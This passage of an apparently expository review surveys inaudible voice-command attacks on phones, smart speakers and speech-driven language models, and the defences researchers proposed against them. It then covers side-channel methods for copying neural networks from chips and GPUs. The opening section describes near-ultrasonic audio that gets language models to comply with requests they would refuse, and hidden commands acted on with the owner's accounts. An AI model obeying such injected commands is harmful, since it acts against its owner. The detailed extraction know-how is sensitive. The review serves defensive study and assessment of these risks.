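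Long instructions are harder to deliver, however. If a device hears each word correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, a 5-word command arrives intact in about 90% of attempts and a 60-word instruction in about 30%. Yan and colleagues had this problem when they dictated a text message through a table. When people talked very loudly during the wake phrase, the phone missed the whole message half the time. The phone also almost always added nearby conversation above 65 decibels to the end of the message.

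Language models may tolerate more errors than this calculation suggests, since they can often work out the meaning of a sentence with a few wrong words. A mistake in a telephone number or an e-mail address would still make the attack fail. Ling and colleagues note that voice interfaces also typically limit recordings to under a minute, or about 150 words at a normal speaking rate.

Ling and colleagues found that near-ultrasonic audio could make commercial and open-source speech-driven language models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and that listeners could not tell anything had been added to the background sound.

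An attacker gains little by getting a model to give a forbidden answer on someone else's phone, since they could ask a model the same question directly. The greater risk is that the model treats hidden speech as the phone owner's and acts on it using the owner's accounts. Ling and colleagues argue that the same channel could carry such commands, but their case study was about refusals.

### Use outside research

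The results in this section come from researchers attacking their own devices or those of volunteers. Sugawara and colleagues write on their project website that they have seen no indication that anyone has maliciously exploited the laser attack. This is weak evidence that nobody has used inaudible commands maliciously, because they do not explain how they looked and the statement does not cover ultrasound or near-ultrasound.

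A victim might not recognise an attack. Ling and colleagues point out that spoken exchanges usually leave nothing for the user to inspect before the system acts. Smart speakers do keep a command log in the owner's account, which Sugawara and colleagues used to check whether a speaker without a screen had understood them. An owner might find a command there that nobody in the house remembers giving, but could easily attribute it to a child, a television or a software error. The transcript alone would not show whether the command had arrived as speech, ultrasound or light. NUIT-type clips would leave better evidence, because the signal has to be present in a video or music file that investigators could examine.

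## Defending speech systems against inaudible commands

Most of the defences that researchers have proposed since 2017 try to block or recognise an inaudible command before the assistant acts on it, because an owner who checks the log will find the command only after the assistant has obeyed it. Others limit what voice commands can do.

### Changing the microphone

The DolphinAttack team first suggested building microphones that do not respond to ultrasound, and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. Extra filtering after the microphone would not be enough, because the microphone itself distorts the signal, so manufacturers could not add this defence to devices already sold. A phone that cannot detect ultrasound may also lose features that depend on it, such as the proximity detection and gesture recognition that Ning and colleagues mention.

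The team's second idea was to cancel the command. A circuit ahead of the filter would detect an amplitude-modulated ultrasonic carrier, recover the command and subtract it from the microphone's output. Ordinary speech would pass unchanged because it has no matching ultrasonic copy. A software update could not add this to an ordinary phone, since the filter removes the ultrasound before the phone digitises the sound. The team did not report tests of either idea.

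### A first classifier

The team tested a software defence. Speech that a microphone has recovered from ultrasound differs slightly from speech recorded normally, mainly between 500 and 1,000 Hz. They made 12 synthetic voices say "Hey Siri" and recorded each both ways. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting examples into two groups, on 10 of the 24 recordings. It correctly sorted the other 14, seven of each kind.

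Catching all seven attacks is weak evidence that the classifier is reliable, because one that missed a third of attacks would still catch seven in a row about 6% of the time. The test also used only one phrase and included no human voices or attempts to disguise the signal.

### The trace that squaring leaves

In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, their 2018 paper on the array of 61 loudspeakers, Roy and colleagues looked for a trace that an attacker could not easily remove. The microphone's distortion squares the incoming ultrasound, which recovers the command m(t) but also adds some of m(t)². A simple model of a vowel is a tone at the voice's pitch p, whose loudness g(t) rises and falls as the person speaks:

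m(t) = g(t) cos(2πpt)

Squaring it gives

m(t)² = ½ g(t)² + ½ g(t)² cos(4πpt)

The first term has no pitch and follows the loudness of the voice. Loudness changes only a few times a second, so this term lies below about 20 Hz, whereas the pitch of a human voice is above 50 Hz. Fans, air conditioning and wind also produce sound at these low frequencies, but that sound does not rise and fall with the speaker's voice.

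The detector therefore measures the power below 50 Hz and checks how closely it follows the power at the voice's pitch. It also checks whether the waveform is lopsided. The square of a signal is never negative, so a command recovered by squaring swings further in one direction than the other, while normal speech is roughly balanced.

An attacker who knows this could play −m(t)² as an ordinary low-frequency sound to cancel the trace. The sound would have to match the trace in strength and timing in the microphone, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel differently through the room and the microphone, and the attacker does not know by how much. The attacker could also add ultrasonic frequencies that produce other signals below 50 Hz. The trace would then follow the voice less closely, but it would have more low-frequency power, which the detector also measures. Roy and colleagues made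 4,000 attempts to disguise a command, most of them with random noise. Some looked like genuine speech on the first two measures, so the researchers added the third.

The detector was tested on 12 hours of recordings, five of human commands and seven of attacks. It caught 99% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Deliberately added noise made little difference, while very loud household noise caused slightly more false alarms. The 98% figure would be lower in a home, where almost every command is genuine. If the test had the same mix of commands and attacks as the recordings, the detector rejected about 3% of genuine commands. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have one rejected roughly every two days.

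The detector needs only software and one microphone, so manufacturers could add it to existing devices. Roy and colleagues expected one setup to work on all devices, but later tests cast doubt on this. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *EarArray*, found the lopsided waveform on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or iPhone SE. They also cite 2019 work by Yitao He and colleagues on how an attacker could hide all three features. When Ning and colleagues recorded the same ultrasonic command on several newer phones, their version of the detector accepted it as genuine on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro. Both groups were presenting rival defences, and Ning and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, which may work less well than the original classifier.

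The detector should also miss laser attacks, which do not rely on squaring and so leave no such trace.

### Comparing several microphones

Roy and colleagues had also considered comparing sound levels across a device's microphones, since ultrasound fades faster than a voice does. This worked well on an Amazon Echo and a Google Home until they aimed two ultrasonic beams from opposite directions, which evened out the levels. They dropped the idea, partly because many devices have only one or two microphones.

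Three years later Zhang and colleagues developed it into EarArray. Sound at 25 kHz has a wavelength of 1.4 cm, much smaller than a smart speaker, so the speaker casts an acoustic shadow and the microphones on its far side receive little. A 500 Hz voice has a wavelength of about 69 cm and bends around the speaker. Zhang and colleagues also cite the air's absorption of ultrasound, but at roughly 1 decibel per metre, absorption lowers the level by only 0.1 decibels across a 10 cm device, so the shadow probably causes most of the difference between microphones. The microphones then square the signal, which makes that difference larger.

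Commercial phones and speakers did not give outside software a separate recording from each microphone, so the researchers built their own test devices. One was a cylinder with a microphone on top and four around the side, and the other was a phone-sized block with three microphones. The researchers played commands from 25 volunteers through a small loudspeaker, then sent commands by ultrasound at three carrier frequencies and from up to 3 m away. The cylinder distinguished the audible commands from the ultrasonic ones with 99% accuracy, and the phone-sized block did so with over 96.8% accuracy. The cylinder also usually identified which quarter of the room an attack came from. Across five different commands, it wrongly rejected at most 1.6% of genuine ones.

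The team also tried to evade its own defence. Hiding the ultrasonic source behind an object, or placing the device near a wall, never reduced accuracy below 97.7%. Placing the device midway between two sources cut the detection rate to 85.7%. Roy and colleagues had found this weakness, although an attacker would need that exact placement to exploit it.

Manufacturers could add EarArray by software update only to devices whose microphones are suitably placed. An iPhone X has four microphones on different sides, but an Amazon Echo has all seven on the top, where the shadow has less effect. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to catch lasers too, since a laser normally hits one microphone while the others record nothing. They did not test this, and an attacker who lit several microphones at once might avoid detection.

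Vibrations sent through a table reach the microphones through the device's body, so the shadow may not form in the same way. Yan and colleagues suggested defending against these attacks by redesigning phones to damp ultrasonic vibrations, or by putting a layer between the phone and the table, like the tablecloth that stopped the attack in their tests. Neuroscience News' *‘Surfing attack’ hacks Siri, Google with ultrasonic waves* reports that they also proposed phone software to distinguish ultrasound from real voices.

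### A cover for the microphone

MetaGuardian, which Ning and colleagues presented in 2025, is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over a device's microphone. It contains small chambers that absorb sound near their resonant frequency:

f = v / (4(h + r))

Here v is the speed of sound, h is the depth of the chamber and r is the radius of its neck. To absorb sound at 25 kHz, h and r must add up to about 3.4 mm. One chamber covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so blocking 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13 chambers. When the chambers are only 0.1 mm apart, they affect one another and each covers a wider band, so three are enough. In simulations, the chambers let through less than 15% of the ultrasound. If this figure refers to sound pressure, squaring would reduce the recovered voice to about 2%. Another part of the cover amplifies sound between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz to disrupt commands hidden in music.

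Ning and colleagues tested the cover on five phones and four smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. It blocked every ultrasonic attack at the ranges reported in earlier research and more than 93% from 0.5 m. The long-range result is weak evidence for the cover, because many of these attacks might have failed without it. The longest range was 19.8 m, and the team used a 3-watt ultrasonic speaker, half the power that Roy and colleagues had needed to reach an Echo from 7.3 m. The devices understood all the genuine commands, which came from 20 volunteers and a speech synthesiser.

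The cover does not warn the owner, so an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed.

The resin is opaque, and when the team shone a 60-milliwatt laser at the cover from five angles, no light reached a sensor behind it. Radio signals injected into the wiring would bypass the cover. Ning and colleagues say it may also fail against attacks that switch frequencies, which they did not test. Vibrations from a table would probably get past it too, since they do not need to enter through the microphone opening.

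Owners can fit the cover without the manufacturer's help, and the design files are public. But the cover is bulky, at about 4 × 2.5 × 1.5 cm for a phone, and it may disable the same ultrasonic features as a redesigned microphone.

### Fighting ultrasound with ultrasound

A 2019 design by He and colleagues included a separate transmitter that cancelled attacks with its own ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues objected that this needed extra equipment and that constant ultrasound could harm people's health and disturb pets. SUAD Defense, which Liu and colleagues published alongside their table attack in 2025, uses the phone's own speaker to repeat a quiet signal d(t) on an 18 kHz carrier.

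Normally this is faint background noise. A spoken command contains no ultrasonic carrier, so mixing it with the defensive signal produces only frequencies near 18 kHz, well above speech. An attack brings its own carrier at a frequency f, and the microphone's squaring multiplies the two signals:

2 cos(2πft) · d(t) cos(2π·18,000t) = d(t) cos(2π(f − 18,000)t) + a part near f + 18,000 Hz

The first part can fall within the speech frequencies and disrupt the hidden command. Liu and colleagues designed d(t) with an algorithm that adjusted it until a speech recogniser got more than 70% of the characters in a command wrong. They varied the timing and carrier frequency of the simulated attacks, because a phone has no information about either in advance.

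The defence blocked more than 98% of DolphinAttack commands and of two kinds of attack through a table, all from 50 cm. The researchers also played a genuine wake phrase 100 times during attacks and found no interference. They report similar results at every carrier frequency they tested, with slightly better protection at higher ones. The equation does not explain this. Against a 21 kHz carrier, the defensive signal lands around 3 kHz, which is within the speech range. Against the 40 kHz carrier that Roy and colleagues' array uses, it would land around 22 kHz, and the phone's filter would remove most of it.

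Liu and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, for example by recording the repeating signal and designing a command to survive it. A laser attack would probably still work, because it has no ultrasonic carrier for the defensive signal to mix with. Many phones could run the defence as software, but the speaker would have to play all the time, and some children and most dogs can hear 18 kHz.

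| Defence | Attacks stopped | Effect on genuine commands | Can existing devices use it? | Tested on attackers who know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (2017) | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 rejected | Yes, with an update | No |
| Squared-term detector (2018) | 99% | About 3% rejected (estimate) | Yes, with an update | Yes, little effect |
| EarArray (2021) | About 99% | Up to 1.6% rejected | Only with suitable microphones | Yes, fell to 85.7% |
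| MetaGuardian (2025) | Over 93% at 0.5 m | None lost | Yes, owner can fit it | No |
| SUAD Defense (2025) | Over 98% at 50 cm | None measured | Yes, with software | No |

### Checking who is speaking

A voice check works whether the command arrives as sound, ultrasound or light, but cloned voices weaken it. The table attack by Liu and colleagues needed only a few seconds of the owner's speech to clone their voice. A voice check still helps against an attack aimed at many people at once, such as a command hidden in a popular video, because the attacker cannot clone every viewer's voice.

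Other systems check for signs that a live person is speaking. VocalPrint uses radar to detect vibrations in the throat, and Speaker-Sonar uses inaudible sound to check that the command came from the user's direction. VocalPrint needs extra hardware that Ning and colleagues consider too bulky for everyday devices. Zhang and colleagues note that Speaker-Sonar fails if the attacker is nearby and moving.

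### Limiting what a voice can do

The owner can also make sure that a voice alone cannot trigger anything harmful. A phone can require a tap, fingerprint or face scan before it sends money or reads out a security code, and an attacker who can only inject sound cannot provide these. A spoken "yes" does not help, because the attacker can inject that too. On-screen confirmation is less convenient for people who are driving or cannot use their hands, and many smart speakers have no screen.

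A spoken PIN gives partial protection, which depends on how many guesses the service allows. At six seconds per guess, an attacker with unlimited attempts could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in about 17 hours, perhaps while the owner was away. If the service stops after three wrong guesses, the attacker's chance of success is 0.03%. Sugawara and colleagues found services that set no limit.

When a language model runs the assistant, having it ask the user for confirmation before it sends data out, spends money or deletes anything would limit the damage from an injected command.

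Manufacturers already offer several of these controls. Alexa requires a spoken PIN before it unlocks a door, and owners can turn off voice purchasing or protect it with a code. Google lets makers of smart-home devices require a confirmation or a PIN for sensitive actions. iPhone owners can stop Siri from responding while the phone is locked. Amazon's Echo speakers also have a button that electronically disconnects the microphones, which blocks commands sent by ultrasound, laser or vibration. It also blocks the owner's commands, so it is most useful when nobody is at home.

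There is less evidence that manufacturers have fixed the problem in the microphone. Liu and colleagues' table attack worked on a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024, seven years after DolphinAttack.

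## Copying neural networks from small chips, 2019–2024

Many phones, cameras and smart speakers run small neural networks on their own chips, for instance to recognise a wake word without sending sound to a server. Every customer therefore receives a copy of the network, which some may want to steal. Manufacturers can lock the chip's memory to prevent anyone from reading the network directly. From 2018, researchers investigated whether an attacker could still recover it from the chip's emanations.

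### From cipher keys to weights

Correlation analysis works on both ciphers and neural networks because both combine data that an attacker may know with secret values. A cipher uses a secret key, and a neural network multiplies its inputs by secret weights.

Neural networks are harder to steal than cipher keys in some respects. The AES algorithm is public, and an attacker needs only 16 key bytes to break it, whereas a network may have millions of weights and a secret architecture. But a copied network still works almost as well if its weights are slightly wrong, while a single wrong bit makes a key useless. Engineers had also spent two decades hardening cipher chips, but Batina, Bhasin and colleagues wrote in *CSI NN* (2019) that they knew of no public neural-network software with any protection against side channels.

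They describe two earlier attacks as much more specialised. One recovered input images from an FPGA's power consumption. The other worked out the structure of two networks from their memory traffic, which the researchers logged with a circuit they had planted in the chip.

### Timing the activation functions

Batina and colleagues attacked two microcontrollers, a simple 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Microcontrollers are cheap single-chip computers found in wearables and smart-home devices. They opened the chip packages and held an electromagnetic probe close to the silicon. They assumed the attacker had legally obtained the device and could feed it random inputs. They believed that, with better antennas, the attack would also work on an unopened chip, but they did not test this.

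A microcontroller computes a neuron's multiplications and activation function one step at a time, and the two look different in a trace. The researchers ran four common activation functions on the 8-bit chip and timed each one in 2,000 traces.

| Activation function | Shortest time (µs) | Average (µs) | Longest time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 184.9 | 210.7 |
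| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 189.1 | 222.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 813.7 | 877.2 |

ReLU is quick because it only replaces negative numbers with zero, while tanh and sigmoid calculate exponentials. Tanh and sigmoid take almost the same time on average, so a single measurement may not tell them apart. The attacker can separate them by trying many inputs, because tanh's times are more symmetrical between positive and negative numbers and its shortest time is much lower.

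### Recovering the weights

The microcontroller resets its data lines to zero before it moves each new value, so the signal varies with the value's Hamming weight (its number of 1 bits). Batina and colleagues therefore ran correlation analysis on the products of the network's weights and the known inputs. They assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5 and searched to two decimal places, which left about 1,000 candidates per weight.

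The chip stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give an exponent and 23 bits give the digits (the mantissa). For example, the chip stores 2.43 as 1.215 × 2¹. An 8-bit chip writes the 32-bit product in four pieces, and the attacker can test each one separately.

An attacker cannot tell a weight of 2.43 from 1.215 or 4.86 by the mantissa alone, because doubling a number changes only its exponent. The attacker then uses the parts that hold the sign and exponent to identify the right candidate. Whole-number guesses that differ by a factor of two, such as 5 and 10, tie in correlation analysis for much the same reason.

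The researchers used 1,000 traces for these tests. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. To save time, it searched only the first seven bits of the mantissa, and truncating 0.89 to seven bits gives about 0.8867. The attack appeared to fail because another mantissa matched the traces better than this expected one, but the value it returned was closer to the real weight.

The signal from the ARM chip was noisier, and the attack needed about twice as many traces. Collecting the extra traces took roughly 20 seconds.

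### Finding the layers

Neurons are easy to count by eye, because each appears in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function. The number of multiplications in each run gives the size of the previous layer. In one network the researchers saw 50 runs of 20 multiplications, which means a layer of 50 neurons with inputs from 20 others.

Boundaries between layers are harder to see, because adjacent layers consist of the same operations. Batina and colleagues found them by running correlation analysis twice on each neuron. They first assumed that the neuron was in the same layer as the previous ones and had the same inputs, then that it was in the next layer and took the outputs of the neurons already recovered as its inputs. Under the wrong assumption, the predicted products are wrong and the correlation is lower.

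Once the attacker has the weights and activation function of the first layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. They can then repeat the process layer by layer to the end of the network. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the attacker can use the same traces for several steps.

### How good the copies were

The team copied three larger networks from the ARM chip.

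| Network | Task | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing measurements of a cipher device | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Reading handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Three convolution layers, three pooling layers, one fully connected layer | Classifying small photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

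(Hidden layers are those between the input and the output, and pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small patches of it.)

The digit-reading network has about 279,000 weights, and the copied weights were off by about 0.0025 on average. The copy and the original differ in accuracy by one image out of the 10,000 tested. Networks with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, but with weight errors this small, few such differences are likely.

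The photograph network was the hardest to copy. It used 8-bit weights, and the correct guess for a weight reached a correlation of only about 0.1, so the researchers needed around 50,000 traces to identify it. When the software also converted each product to 8 bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough.

The attack did not target the settings of convolution layers, such as filter size, stride (how far the filter moves at each step) and padding (how the image's edges are handled), as Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay note in *AI Attacks AI*. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) add in *TPUXtract* that it did not extract biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. They also call weight extraction on the 32-bit chip unsuccessful, although Batina and colleagues report recovering a weight of 2.453 from it. The two groups may differ on how precisely an attacker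 must recover a weight.

### Recovering the input instead

An attacker who already knows the weights can reverse the calculation to look for the input, such as a patient's medical record. This is difficult because the input changes every time, so the attacker has only one trace of each.

*CSI Neural Network*, a 2018 preprint by Batina and colleagues, describes a way to recover a network's input values from a single trace. The first hidden layer multiplies each input value by a different weight for every neuron. The attacker cuts the trace into pieces, one for each multiplication, and treats them as separate measurements of the same input value. About 20 multiplications were enough to recover a value reliably, and Batina and colleagues expect the attack to work well on networks with at least 40 neurons in that layer.

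### Chips that do many things at once

Gupta and colleagues point out that microcontrollers are comparatively easy targets because they carry out operations one after another. Companies increasingly run networks on accelerators, chips built to do thousands of multiplications at once. On an accelerator, a guess about one weight predicts only a tiny part of the signal, and the rest acts as noise.

Published attacks on the weights in accelerators had only partial success. In 2021 Won and colleagues found signals related to the weights in Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a USB accelerator, but could not recover all the weights, even though the network's weights were binary and should be the easiest to guess. Gongye and colleagues later extracted the weights of the first two layers of an image network from an accelerator running on an FPGA.

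A network's architecture is easier to recover. Gupta and colleagues measured the power consumption of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. They first trained neural networks on power traces from models whose settings they knew. They then recovered the settings of LeNet, a small image network, with more than 95% accuracy, even though the chip worked on several operations at once and Linux was running other tasks.

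Training in advance works less well when the victim's network is unfamiliar, because a layer's signal depends on the layers before it as well as on its own settings. For example, a pooling layer takes longer if the convolution layer before it has 32 filters instead of 8, because it must process four times as much data. To cover every case, an attacker would have to train on every combination of layers, and there are soon too many to manage.

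### Guessing one layer at a time

Kurian and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, avoided this problem by making their reference recordings during the attack. They attacked the Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator for cameras, sensors and similar devices. Google had not published the chip's internal details, including its clock frequency, so the team first had to find out what to measure.

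The researchers removed the fan and heatsink, scanned the chip's surface with a probe and found the strongest signal at 500 MHz. This fits the 4 trillion operations a second that Google advertises. If the chip contains a grid of 64 × 64 multipliers, as other researchers had assumed, at 500 MHz it would perform about 2 trillion multiplications and 2 trillion additions a second.

The team then listed the settings that a layer might have.

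| Type of layer | Possible settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (a cheaper version that filters each channel separately) | 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 patch sizes × 2 types × 2 strides × 2 paddings | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
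| **Total** | | **5,528** |

An attacker who had to guess all N layers of a network at once would face 5,528ᴺ possible architectures. A 28-layer network, the smallest the team tested, would have about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴.

The attack is feasible because a layer's signal depends on earlier layers but not on later ones, so the attacker can identify the first layer without knowing the rest. The attacker builds 5,528 small networks, one for each possible first layer, runs them on the chip and records a trace of each as a template. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates the correlation at every position. The best match gives the layer's settings and the point in the trace where it starts.

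The attacker then builds 5,528 new networks that all begin with the layer just identified and differ only in the second layer. The attacker repeats this for each later layer until the end of the victim's trace. A network with N layers requires 5,528 × N templates, or 154,784 for 28 layers.

Recording and comparing the templates took about three hours per layer, or roughly two seconds per template. At that rate, the 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest network the team tested, with 242 layers, about a month. The researchers suggest trying the most likely settings first to save time.

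The real number of settings may be larger than 5,528. The list allows only powers of two from 8 to 2,048 for the number of filters, but the standard versions of MobileNet V2 and Inception V3, two of the networks that Kurian and colleagues attacked, have layers with 96 and 192 filters. They say that an attacker can extend the list. Allowing every multiple of 8 up to 2,048 would raise the total to 17,384 settings, and the time to about nine hours per layer at the same speed. The total time would still grow only in proportion to the number of layers.

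### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 image-processing networks and report an average accuracy of 99.91%, with no errors on 14 of them. They counted the corrections needed to turn the recovered list of settings into the true one, divided by the length of the list, and subtracted the result from 100%. MobileNet V2 has 308 settings in 63 layers, and the attack got one wrong, detecting a layer of 965 neurons as one of 963, for an accuracy of 99.67%.

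The figure excludes connections between non-adjacent layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The trace shows that such a layer exists, but does not directly show where both of its inputs come from. For layers that add their inputs, the team found the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal, but they did not work out how an attacker would do this to a victim's network. The method failed for layers that join their inputs end to end. In the experiments, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. A wrong guess did not affect the recovery of later layers, but the copy would still be wired incorrectly.

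The attack also does not recover any weights, which the paper lists as a limitation. The standard-size MobileNet V2 has about 3.5 million weights, compared with the 308 settings the attack looked for. A thief would get an untrained network and would need data and computing power to train it.

Dark Reading's *With 'TPUXtract,' Attackers Can Steal Orgs' AI Models* correctly explains that the team inferred the settings that define a network's structure, but it wrongly claims that attackers can "recreate a model in its entirety" and obtain its training data. The article quotes Kurian as saying that the number of guesses needed to find all the settings at once is "N raised to K", where N is the number of layers and K the number of settings per layer, but the formula should be K to the power N. She also says that the team could recreate a network within a day, but at three hours per layer, a day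 covers only eight layers.

The article also quotes her suggestion that a competitor could copy ChatGPT this way. ChatGPT runs on servers in data centres, where a competitor could not put a probe on the chip, and its models are far larger than the image networks in these tests.

The team informed Google of the vulnerability. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) has since examined how to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs.

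### Attacks through a shared chip

An attacker may not need a probe if the victim's network runs on an FPGA that several customers share. In 2021 Yicheng Zhang and colleagues placed small monitoring circuits on the same chip as the victim's network. Each was a loop of logic gates that switched back and forth continuously. When the network drew more current, the supply voltage dipped and the loop slowed, so counting its cycles gave a rough power trace.

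They recovered the types of layers and many of their settings, although Kurian and colleagues note that the tests covered only three well-known networks and assumed a limited range of settings. Gupta and colleagues say the method works only where a cloud provider lets several customers use the same FPGA at once. The attacker can then be anywhere in the world. Meyers (2026) has since demonstrated practical attacks on realistic FPGA accelerators, and also considers shared use a source of risk.

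### What the attacker must have

All of these methods except the shared-chip attack require physical access to the device. The attacks on the microcontrollers and the Edge TPU also needed a probe at the chip's surface, and the researchers had to open the package or remove the cooling to place it.

These experiments also relied on access that a finished product might not allow. Batina and colleagues used signals that marked the start and end of each computation, and Kurian and colleagues programmed the board to signal when the network started. Both teams chose the inputs. Without the timing signals, an attacker would have to find the computation in a long recording.

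An attacker with an identical device has a much easier task, because they can run known networks on it and see what their signals look like. TPUXtract goes further and assumes that the attacker can load test networks onto the same hardware that runs the victim's network. A locked product might not allow this. The attacker could instead make the templates on a second board of the same model, but small differences between chips and in probe position could worsen the matches.

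In *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, Sharma (2025) examined this problem on a Xilinx FPGA accelerator. Sharma trained a program on signals from one board and tested it on signals from another board and on architectures absent from its training data.

Someone who has bought the product can meet these conditions most easily, so companies that sell devices containing valuable networks have the most to lose. Batina and colleagues suggest that side channels could reveal the remaining secrets when such a company has adapted a public model, but they did not test this.

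## Reading a network's architecture from a GPU, 2021–2026

A GPU does many calculations at once, but with most networks it usually finishes one step before starting the next. Signals far too coarse to reveal individual weights can therefore show the type, order and size of the layers.

In *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU* (2021), Chmielewski and Weissbart worked out a network's number of layers and neurons and its types of activation function from the electromagnetic signals of a Jetson Nano and their timing. The Jetson Nano is a small Nvidia computer that Arefin and Serwadda later recorded with microphones. Other researchers moved on to full-sized graphics cards, which can run much deeper networks.

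### A $3 sensor on the power cable

The current that a GPU draws changes with each operation, and so does the magnetic field around its power cable. Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the cable and took about 47,000 readings a second. The signal depended on the kind of operation but not on the numbers being processed. The GPU waits for all its cores to finish one step before starting the next, and the signal drops sharply during this pause, marking the boundary between steps.

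The attacker needs a single recording, made while the network processes one batch of inputs. They must know the size of the inputs, but not their values or the network's outputs. The batch has to be large enough to keep the GPU busy, typically 64 to 96 images for networks that classify full-sized photographs.

The researchers trained a classifier to label each reading of the signal with an operation, such as convolution or pooling. It also considers the readings before and after, because some operations usually follow others. The training data came from recordings of 500 networks, some random and some variants of well-known designs. Deep-learning software logs when each operation runs, so the training labels came automatically. The log and the sensor used different clocks, so the team started each recording with a short burst of heavy work and used the resulting spike to line them up.

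On an Nvidia Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. Three-quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which take a long time and which the classifier almost never missed, and this raised the overall figure. It recognised only 51% of the readings from sigmoid functions and 56% from tanh, because these steps are so short that the sensor barely detects them.

Kurian and colleagues used a stricter test for TPUXtract. They counted the corrections that the recovered list of steps needed and divided by the true length. The result is the normalised Levenshtein distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. The average over 64 test networks was 0.118, and 40 of them matched exactly, so the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or nearly one correction for every three steps.

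### Making the layers fit together

Maia and colleagues then estimated each layer's hyperparameters from the height and duration of its part of the signal, using a separate small neural network for each type of setting. For convolution layers, these estimates were 96–97% accurate. But even a few mistakes can describe a network that could not run, because the output of each layer must be the right size for the next. For a convolution layer, the width of the output image is

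w_out = ⌊(w_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1)/s + 1⌋

where w_in is the width of the input, p is the padding, k is the width of the filter, s is the stride and d is the dilation (the spacing between the points that the filter reads, usually 1). The half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the estimates for one layer are an input 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel filter, padding of 1, a stride of 1 and an output of 32. The formula gives an output of 30, so at least one estimate is wrong. Changing the padding from 1 to 2 makes the output 32, and so does changing the filter from 5 to 3.

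The researchers looked for the whole numbers that satisfied all these constraints with the smallest sum of squared changes to the estimates. In the example, changing the padding adds 1² = 1 to the sum and changing the filter adds 2² = 4, so the method would change the padding. Integer programming problems like this one can be very slow to solve. The team therefore treated the estimates of stride and dilation, which vary little in practice, as correct, which made the remaining constraints linear. Standard software could then handle more than 1,000 settings at once.

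As a final check, the team trained seven reconstructed networks to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Six came within 2 percentage points of the originals' accuracy. The seventh, AlexNet, scored about 85% when reconstructed from recordings of any of four GPUs, while the original scored 81.7%. A copy that consistently beats the original is probably not exact, so similar accuracy is only a loose test of whether the architecture is right.

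The attack works best if the attacker trains the classifier on the same model of GPU as the target. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 labelled about 94.5% of readings correctly on another in a different computer, so the attacker does not need the same physical card. When the researchers trained on five cards and tested on a sixth, accuracy ranged from 61.3% for the GTX 960, an older model, to 93.9% for a GTX 1080. The method also assumes that the network is a simple chain, so it does not handle complicated branching.

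### Signals that cross the room

Placing a sensor on the cable requires access to the computer, but the card also gives off radio waves that travel much further. Two 2022 studies by overlapping teams investigated these waves.

Graphics cards save energy by switching their memory clock between several speeds. Each speed produces a signal at its own radio frequency, and the signal lasts only while the card runs at that speed. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022) that the pattern of switches reveals what the user is doing, because opening a web page gives the card a distinctive series of jobs. They tested six cards from Nvidia and AMD.

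The team trained a classifier to recognise which of 50 popular websites the Chrome browser was opening. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. From 6 m away, the longest distance their office allowed, the classifier was right 93.2% of the time for an Nvidia GTX 1650 and 78.3% for an AMD RX 580 in an all-metal case. The researchers assumed the victim visited only sites on the list. The AMD cards were vulnerable only under Linux. The researchers could also detect when someone pressed a key, but not which key. With an RTX 3060, this worked even when keystrokes were only 30 milliseconds apart.

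Plaster walls hardly weakened the signal, by 1.3 decibels at most. Concrete walls about 15 cm thick weakened it by 4 to 9 decibels.

Keeping the memory clock at a fixed speed, an obvious defence, made the leak worse on the Nvidia cards. A steady carrier appeared at one-eighth of the memory's data rate, and its strength varied with the amount of data the card was reading and writing. On an RTX 3060 running Windows, accuracy in identifying websites rose from 63.9% to 89.1%, probably because clock switches reveal only changes in workload, while the modulated carrier also reveals activity within each job. When the researchers reported the problem, Nvidia said it would consider the findings in future designs, and AMD said it had not identified an effective fix.

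This second leak matters more for neural networks. When an Nvidia card runs a network, it moves to a high performance level and stays there, so the steady carrier appears without anyone setting a fixed clock speed. Liang, Zhan and colleagues used this carrier in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022) to look for a network's layers. The memory of their RTX 2080 transferred data at 13,600 MHz, which put the carrier at 1,700 MHz.

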